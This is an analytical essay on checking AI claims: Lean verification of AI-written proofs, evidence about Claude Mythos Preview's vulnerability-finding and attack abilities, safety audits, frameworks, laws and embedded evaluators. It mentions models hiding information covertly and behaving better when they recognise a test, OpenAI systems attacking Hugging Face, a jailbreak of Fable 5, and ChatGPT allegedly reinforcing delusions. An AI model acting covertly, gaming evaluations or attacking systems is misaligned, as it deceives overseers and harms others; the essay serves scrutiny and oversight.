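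Checking hundreds of long proofs by hand would take years. Even in ordinary times, no mathematician can personally verify every result she relies on, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". If someone writes a theorem and its proof as code, Lean, a program introduced in 2013, can check that every step follows, so mathematicians don't have to do it by hand. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn papers did not.

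Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, explains that Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but not that the statement means what the paper's author intended. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem says that if *n* is at least 3, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. Someone might write this in Lean using "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. The statement in the code would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would never accept a proof of that statement, but a different mistake could turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and Lean would accept a proof of that.

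This is much harder to check for some results than for others. One of the most important results in OpenAI's release concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Leech and colleagues note that its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, which leaves little room for trickery. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom proved in Lean the same month, is at the other extreme. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof works, and Xena had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked all of the difficult ones carefully.

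Sometimes the code covers only part of a paper. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise. It would be a mistake to repeat "45% came with Lean code" as "a computer has checked 45% of the results". Xena stresses that people hadn't yet done many of these checks, and sees no reason to expect them to fail.

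Someone also has to run the code, and an independent checker may need the company's help to do it. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until he had seen the code compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

We can't tell from the three withdrawals how many of the other papers contain errors, because someone has to read a paper closely or formalise it to find out. By 10 October OpenAI had repaired 14 others, and Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for mathematics at this level. Errors can also spread between papers, as the sign error did. The release's proof on Hilbert's tenth problem, about whether any procedure can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other papers in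 the release.

Some experts also accused OpenAI of research misconduct over its ten results in August, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. Breaches of academic norms matter to the people they affect, but a paper can break those norms and still contain a valid proof.

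Specialists who are wary of some of the excitement don't dispute that AI can prove theorems. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) said they were "deeply concerned" by calls to formalise everything as fast as possible, but also wrote that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems". Weil's deleted post of October 2025 was not evidence for or against this ability, and anyone who concluded from it that OpenAI's models couldn't solve open problems was wrong within three months.

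## A test case: the AI model its maker called too dangerous to release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page of fairly coherent text, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released a small version straight away, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Sceptics now cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, were among GPT-2's authors, and accuses them of repeating the same tactic for seven years: "Scare, hype, release." But the lack of misuse is weak evidence that the warning was wrong, because OpenAI had warned about the full model, which the public didn't have for most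 of 2019. The episode is still a reason to check the next such warning carefully, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a good case for this because outsiders have tested it.

### What Anthropic claimed

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public. Instead it gave about 50 partners access so they could fix important software before attackers had similar models. It called this effort Project Glasswing and committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

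Anthropic justified holding the model back by citing two abilities. One was finding vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in software that an intruder could use. The other was exploiting them, which means building something that uses the mistake to crash a machine or take it over. An attacker normally needs both abilities, but a defender can often fix a vulnerability without exploiting it.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) said in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical account, that Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. They reported that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts,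 while Mythos did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. Carlini and colleagues called these results "a watershed moment for security" and warned that attackers could benefit first if developers released such models carelessly.

Outsiders could check very little of it at the time. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that withholding them made some claims hard to verify, and published cryptographic fingerprints of several unreleased documents. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can compute its fingerprint and confirm that the company had it in April and hasn't altered it since. This can prove that a report existed, but it can't show that the flaw it describes is serious.

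### The sceptics' case

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, objected that none of this was a new ability. Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 unknown flaws. On a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, Mythos scored 83.1% against 66.6% for Opus 4.6, which Newport considered solid but incremental. The same scores can sound more dramatic when stated as failure rates, which fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%.

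In April Marcus gave other reasons for doubt in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He said the test was easier than a real attack because Anthropic had turned off "sandboxing", a protection that limits what an intruder can reach. He also thought the model was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors. He may have been right about its general ability. *Claude Mythos #3*, by thezvi, describes an analysis by Ramez Naam in which Mythos was ahead of Anthropic's own trend but not of the trend across all companies. Another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, disputed whether the analysis meant much. Even if Mythos was on trend overall, it could still be well ahead in one skill. Marcus also conceded that the demonstration proved a need for better regulation and better technical defences, which people who quote him tend to leave out.

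Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, was blunter. "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion," he wrote on 9 April, according to NewsX. He was replying to a post by AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws. AISLE had also supplied the evidence that sceptics favoured most.

For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, gave small, cheap models the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight detected a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest cost 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

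Fort himself acknowledged the test's main limit, which was that he had given the models the faulty code and some context, whereas Mythos had to find it in a very large body of software. He wrote that the experiments did not show that such models could discover and exploit the flaw on their own. The models did worse on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. Only one of the eight worked out the whole problem, and another declared the code robust.

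A follow-up test weakened the FreeBSD result further. After a reader raised the issue, Fort showed six of the models the same code after its developers had fixed it. Three still reported a flaw in every run, and only one gave the right answer all three times. If a model reports a flaw whether or not there is one, its report has a likelihood ratio of one. Fort concluded that the system around the model, which filters out false alarms, matters more than the model. This is plausible, but Fort has a commercial interest in the conclusion because his company sells such systems.

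People repeated the test's results much more widely than its caveats. Newport seems to have counted the test twice, once as Fort's work and once as the work of the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, who was apparently describing Fort's results. Newport also quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had cited the same test, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A reader could easily have taken these for three separate confirmations.

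In the only real second test, the security firm Vidoc tried two larger models that were already on sale, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD finding in all three runs, and GPT-5.4 in none. Anthropic's previous model could therefore recognise the oldest flaw described in the announcement, which supports Newport's argument better than anything the small models did.

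### Tests of its ability to attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos for itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each of these tasks covers a single skill, so AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16.

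The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, and that nobody could say for sure how it would do against strong defences. The lack of defenders also affects how to interpret the success rate of 3 in 10, because an attacker who can retry freely needs only one success, but on a guarded network the first failure may expose him.

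AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later tests of a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed the company network simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, of an industrial system, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had failed to do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company network in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first Mythos. A competitor had therefore caught up within weeks with the version AISI first tested, though by then Anthropic had a better one.

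In June Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses them to estimate that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Because the intervals overlap, it is more certain that both models beat the trend than that Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5.

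Epoch AI also explained why informed people had disagreed. Some had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos that was hardly better, and others had relied on nearly saturated benchmarks. Newer tests separated the models more clearly. One of them, ExploitBench, keeps standard protections on, which partly addresses Marcus's point about the easy test. However, it doesn't require the model to break out of the browser's sandbox.

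Anthropic's claim of a leap in exploitation is therefore supported. Epoch AI's index includes some scores that Anthropic reported for its own model, but AISI built its own simulations and also found a clear improvement. The four break-ins that Anthropic later disclosed to investors show that its models can get into some real systems as well as simulated ones. The claim about engineers with no security training is only partly supported. It rests on Anthropic's anecdotes, and neither AISI nor Epoch AI tested novices, but if a model can carry out a whole attack unaided, its user presumably doesn't need much skill.

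### Whether it was better at finding flaws

The evidence on discovery looks even more dramatic at first. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations that had used Mythos. In April the total was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above.

However, these organisations had also started searching much harder. Anthropic was giving out up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI had begun a similar programme. A company that spends ten times as much looking for flaws will find more with any decent model. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. This comparison has the same problem unless Mozilla put equal effort into both searches.

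The most discouraging result came from curl, a data transfer tool with more than twenty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that someone with access to Mythos had scanned the code for him and sent a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team decided that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model "was primarily marketing", but acknowledged that he had seen it work on only one codebase.

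Curl is an unusual codebase, because other AI tools had already prompted between 200 and 300 fixes in the preceding months. Mythos might have found little because it was no better than those tools or because hardly anything was left to find, and Stenberg's result doesn't show which. Either way, the result suggests that earlier AI tools were already very good at this work, as Stenberg stressed. He also praised the rest of the report, which described about twenty minor bugs with barely any false alarms.

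The security firm XBOW came closer to a fair comparison. Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 on its tests, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. But XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. AISLE later noted that in one FreeBSD release cycle, Anthropic and AISLE were each publicly credited with three flaws. AISLE chose the example, and six flaws is a small sample, but it compares what the two companies found in real software, so it is stronger evidence than the test in which Fort showed small models where to look.

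Anthropic's claim of a leap in discovery is partly supported. Mythos finds flaws very well and probably wastes less of people's time on false ones, which matters when those people are overworked volunteers. It is still unclear whether it finds many more flaws than other models for the same money. Someone could settle this by giving Mythos and several other models the same budget to search a year-old version of a program, then counting how many of the flaws confirmed since then each model finds. The models would have to be kept from looking up the answers, and some may have seen the fixes in training.

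### How many of the flaws were serious

In April Carlini and colleagues reported that human experts had checked 198 of the model's findings and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Later results were weaker. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, said that Mythos had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating.

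The software's maintainers were even harsher about Claude's severity ratings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months after the launch. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers know their own code best, though they may also be inclined to play down its faults. The three checks covered different sets of flaws, so they don't prove that the model's judgment got worse, but they suggest that the 89% in the announcement gave too favourable an impression.

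Even so, if only half of the 6,202 are serious, that is still about 3,100, so the claim of "thousands" would hold for the open-source flaws alone. Anthropic's partners reported more than 10,000 others in their own software. But Anthropic has not shown the public most of the evidence. The ledger listed only 2,736 of the 26,153 findings and marked 202 as fixed. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard gave a different number of fixes, 421. He wrote in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that, in July, more than 150 findings had passed the disclosure deadline with no update. The claim is partly supported, and the company could strengthen it by publishing what it has promised.

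Garrity goes too far on one point. He doubts that about 91% of the findings are real, because the ledger contains more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones. But 245 is 9% of the ledger, about what a 91% success rate would produce. That share could still rise, since maintainers haven't dealt with most of the rest. The low number of fixes is also poor evidence that the flaws are imaginary. Anthropic says human checking is the bottleneck, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down to give them more time to write patches.

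### Whether it was too dangerous to release

On 22 May Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos. Eighteen days later it released such a model to the public. Marcus thought the release showed that the warning had been hype.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the new model, Fable 5, refused cybersecurity requests and passed them to a less capable model, so the public still did not get what Anthropic had withheld. Anthropic had said in May that it would release such models once it had better safeguards, so the release was consistent with its warning, provided that the safeguards worked. Eighteen days is a short time to go from lacking adequate safeguards to having them, and at least one person soon found a way past them. Anthropic called this "a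 potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to Willison (2026), but it prompted the US government to act, and by 18 June the government was blocking foreigners from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that LeCun compared the ban to outlawing the printing press.

Governments shared some of Anthropic's concern. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now'*). A day later, Fadilpašić reported that tests of Mythos had found flaws in secret US government systems (2026, *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*). These agencies don't sell AI models, so their warnings are not advertising, although the warnings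 may depend partly on information from developers.

So far, attackers have used few of the flaws found with the help of AI. Garrity counted 1,061 such flaws. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. They had used one of the 126 flaws that Project Glasswing had officially published by July. Recorded Future (2026), a threat-intelligence company, found that in the first half of the year AI mostly helped attackers do what they were already doing. But the median time between the publication of a flaw and the first sign of its use in an attack fell from 120 days to 80.

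These figures don't settle whether Anthropic was right to hold the model back. Anthropic warned about attackers having such a model, while Garrity mostly counted flaws that defenders had found and reported. The record would also look much the same whether withholding Mythos prevented a wave of attacks or there was never any danger. Sceptics could point out that GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe, but the comparison is only partial because Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5.5 was weaker than Mythos at exploitation.

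### Who went beyond the evidence

Thomas Friedman of The New York Times wrote that if Mythos became widely available, every criminal and terrorist group would be able to "hack any major infrastructure system". *How scary is Claude Mythos?* said that the model could "break into almost any computer on Earth". AISI had shown that it could sometimes take over a small, undefended network after someone let it in. Carlini and colleagues had claimed more than AISI had shown, but less than either of these statements.

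Sceptics also overstated their case. Newport suggested that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with its results on AISI's simulations. Two months later, with much more evidence available, Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The evidence on discovery is mixed enough to justify doubt but not such a flat denial, and XBOW's tests suggest that Mythos is better. Schneier had a stronger case when he complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain.

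The critics were right that the announcement served Anthropic. It brought enormous publicity, and Marcus notes that the company's valuation jumped afterwards. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was also holding the model back until it had enough computing power to serve customers. If so, the company told the public only its more flattering reason. Critics could then fairly fault its candour, and the omission would fit Altman's charge of "fear-based marketing". But Anthropic's reasons did not affect AISI's result of 22 steps out of 32.

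In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, Ingram compares the company to the boy who cried wolf, except that this boy is also selling shares in Wolf Inc. Ingram adds that people who use the fable to dismiss a warning usually forget that it ends with a real wolf eating the sheep.

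## When a company says its AI is safe

A company that sells an AI model benefits much more obviously from calling it safe than from calling it dangerous, because customers prefer safe products and regulators are less likely to interfere with them. Nearly every developer would say its model is safe whether or not it was, so the statement alone is almost no evidence that the model is safe. It becomes useful evidence only when something makes it hard to say falsely, such as an outsider with access to the company's records.

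"Safe" can also mean several things. A developer may mean that its product is safe for the people who use it, which is a claim about how often harm occurs. Testing that claim requires data from real use, including long conversations and users who are young or ill, and a comparison with what users would otherwise have done. One terrible transcript proves that a chatbot can do harm, but it is little evidence of how often harm occurs among hundreds of millions of users.

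Sometimes the developer means that a model passed tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A model passes if it fails at the task, but it may fail only because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. The result is only convincing if the developer explains how hard the testers tried and why it thinks the model was performing as well as it could. Even a convincing result doesn't rule out other harms, such as the model encouraging a user's delusions.

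A developer may also claim to follow its own safety framework, the document that sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Outsiders can check this claim only if the framework is precise enough for them to tell when the company has violated it, and if they have a record of what the company did.

Finally, a company may claim to be more responsible than its rivals. Supporting this claim requires measuring all of them in the same way, and the claim can be true even if the company's precautions are poor, as long as its rivals' are worse.

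### Safety scores that mostly measure capability

Safetywashing means presenting work or policies as making AI safer when they do little for safety. It can be unintentional. A researcher might sincerely believe that her training method makes models more truthful, when any more capable model would show the same improvement.

*Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, examined how easily gains in capability could be presented as progress in safety. The researchers combined dozens of language models' scores on ordinary tests of ability, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score for each model, which accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in those tests. They then calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark followed the capability score. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both,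 and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated.

Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgment, both had correlations of about 0.8 with general capability. A developer could therefore raise its score on either just by training a more capable model. WMDP, which tests for knowledge that could help someone make weapons, had a correlation of about −0.9 when less knowledge counted as safer, so more capable models tended to be more dangerous by that measure. The models in the study are long obsolete and the correlations may have changed, but anyone can repeat the method on newer ones.

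A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users whatever the reason. But a high correlation undermines a developer's claim to have done something special for safety. To support that claim, the developer would have to show that its model scores better than others of similar capability. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety, since scores on a badly designed test may be unrelated to anything.

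Later research had a different problem, because models can often tell when they are being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, reported that training had made OpenAI's o3 model less likely to act covertly, for instance by hiding information from its users. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. They compared the same model before and after the training, so the drop wasn't just a side effect of building a more capable model. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this recognition made it behave better. An unknown share of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

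### Audits of what companies promised

Sixteen companies promised the White House in 2023 and 2024 that they would, among other things, test their models for dangers and protect them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the companies' eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

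The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon made up the rest of the top six, and each scored at least 60%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and eleven scored zero.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it in detail. Apple signed a year after OpenAI, so it had only about five months to produce evidence. The scores are best understood as measuring how much of each promise an outsider could confirm. An average of 53% is poor by that standard, since the companies made the promises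 publicly and presumably wanted credit for them.

Safety frameworks deal more directly with catastrophe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

Low marks were to be expected, since nuclear power has had decades to develop its safety practices, but the standard wasn't simply out of reach. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as serious as whether to pause development, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken a commitment. The scores measure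 only what the companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than its framework requires.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers both policies and conduct. A panel of experts grades companies using public information and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five (xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba) got some form of D. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe caused by losing control of its AI.

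The institute campaigns against developing superintelligence, so low grades suit its message, but it publishes the evidence behind them for anyone to check.

Anthropic and OpenAI can each point to two of these audits in which no rival did better overall. Both could honestly use the results to advertise themselves as more responsible than most competitors, but a score of 34% or a grade of C+ doesn't support telling customers that their AI is safe.

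### Rewriting the frameworks

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by weakening it. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification. They also found that outsiders often couldn't tell a sensible revision from a retreat, because the companies hadn't explained what they had changed and why.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework and stopped treating persuasion as one of the catastrophic risks it tracks, saying it would address persuasion through its usage rules and by monitoring for misuse. It also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI said that before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

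These conditions make the exception easier to defend, though OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met most of them. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (those trained further for a particular purpose), and that OpenAI had left this out of its list of changes. OpenAI may have considered the change minor, but readers who relied on its summary would have missed it.

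Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral promise to pause the training of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. The promise had been in its framework since 2023. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others carried on, less careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The new version added regular public reports on the risks of its models, a published list of safety goals, and outside reviews of some reports.

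Critics thought the company had abandoned the promise as soon as keeping it might become expensive. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, saw value in the new reports but worried that danger could grow gradually with no fixed threshold to trigger a warning.

Anthropic's argument may well be strategically right. But the company could have made the same argument in 2023, when it already had competitors, and the original promise was valuable mainly because it was supposed to hold under this kind of pressure. Anyone assessing a developer's current promises should therefore give them less weight, because the developer may rewrite them later. Still, revising a promise openly is much better than quietly breaking it, and the new reports gave outsiders more to check.

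### What a false assurance can cost

Investors can sue over false statements in a share filing, but that doesn't help a member of the public who reads a company's blog. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly fills this gap. It forbids frontier developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. The law defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

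Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead people about whether they do. The ban on false statements exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that declared its model harmless after a cursory test might struggle to show that the statement was reasonable.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. At the rate it was earning in the first half of 2026, Anthropic takes in that much every 16 minutes. The fine alone is therefore unlikely to deter a large developer, though a company officially found to have lied about catastrophic risk could lose far more money through lost customers and other lawsuits.

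A vague framework also makes a violation hard to prove. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company treated as high-risk for cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI had released the model without safeguards its framework required to protect against misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also act on its own for long periods, and conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that it was legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. The law thus gives companies some reason to write vaguely, because it is easier to prove that a company broke a precise promise.

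The law also protects employees who report certain dangers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, had recommended whistleblower protection and outside evaluation as part of a policy of "trust but verify". Whistleblowers may discourage false assurances more than the fine does, because employees are most likely to know when an assurance is false.

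SB 53's ban doesn't cover a chatbot that harms one person at a time, but older consumer protection laws can. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that the chatbot then reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violent attacks. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company of claiming ChatGPT is safe while "lying to Iowans". The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

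OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other products lack. It pointed to parental controls and break reminders, said that no system can be perfect, and offered to work with states on industry-wide rules. The states say that the product harms its users, and OpenAI's answer is partly a comparison with other products. A company can protect children better than its competitors do and still not protect them well.

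In *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, Neely (2026) interprets the states' suits against OpenAI as being about what the company said, not whether its model is dangerous. That seems too narrow, because the states also object to how OpenAI designed the product. But Neely is right that a company's safety marketing can now get it into legal trouble. A state might win by proving that OpenAI misled customers, without having to prove how much harm ChatGPT does overall.

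No court has tested the allegations yet, and the attorneys general may gain votes from them. But the courts can make OpenAI hand over internal records, which none of the audits could do. If OpenAI has measured how often ChatGPT responds badly to people in crisis, those figures would be better evidence than anything either side has said to the press.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Courts usually examine a company's records only after someone has been hurt. Outside evaluators can step in earlier, but until recently they often got only the finished version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, because it arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage inside the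 company before anyone outside has used it.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman promised the same access at OpenAI.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to get this access. Six METR staff had company hardware, office space and internal tools, according to Neely. METR had already been studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews for that project and put in the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks.

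On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is limited. Apollo has six people inside the company for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

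Access to staff is one of the main differences from what Altman promised. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, they have to involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages, and that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI answered that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

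Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. One of the assessors has said the same about its own access, which makes the conclusion hard to dispute. OpenAI could still keep the promise later, and it and Transluce have agreed that they intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

#### What the evaluators can publish

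Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove information from them. Neely says these redactions are limited to categories set in advance, but METR describes broader terms for its study of research speed. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on missing evidence.

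Anthropic's reason is plausible, because details of how a company speeds up its research would be very useful to competitors, and spreading them could be dangerous. But as a result, readers can't fully check METR's conclusions and must largely take its word for them, as they previously had to take Anthropic's. This is still an improvement, since METR has much less to gain from a reassuring answer.

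OpenAI can ask its assessors to remove confidential information too. It can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just for being unfavourable, and both Apollo and Transluce may explain how redactions affected their conclusions. Two other restrictions could matter more. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get Transluce's full findings.

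METR's work at Anthropic has already shown what inside access can add. Anthropic treats a rapid speed-up of AI research as a warning sign, because models that help build their successors might advance faster than anyone can make them safe. In a public report that August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, which METR was allowed to read. The central estimate there was just under twofold, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible.

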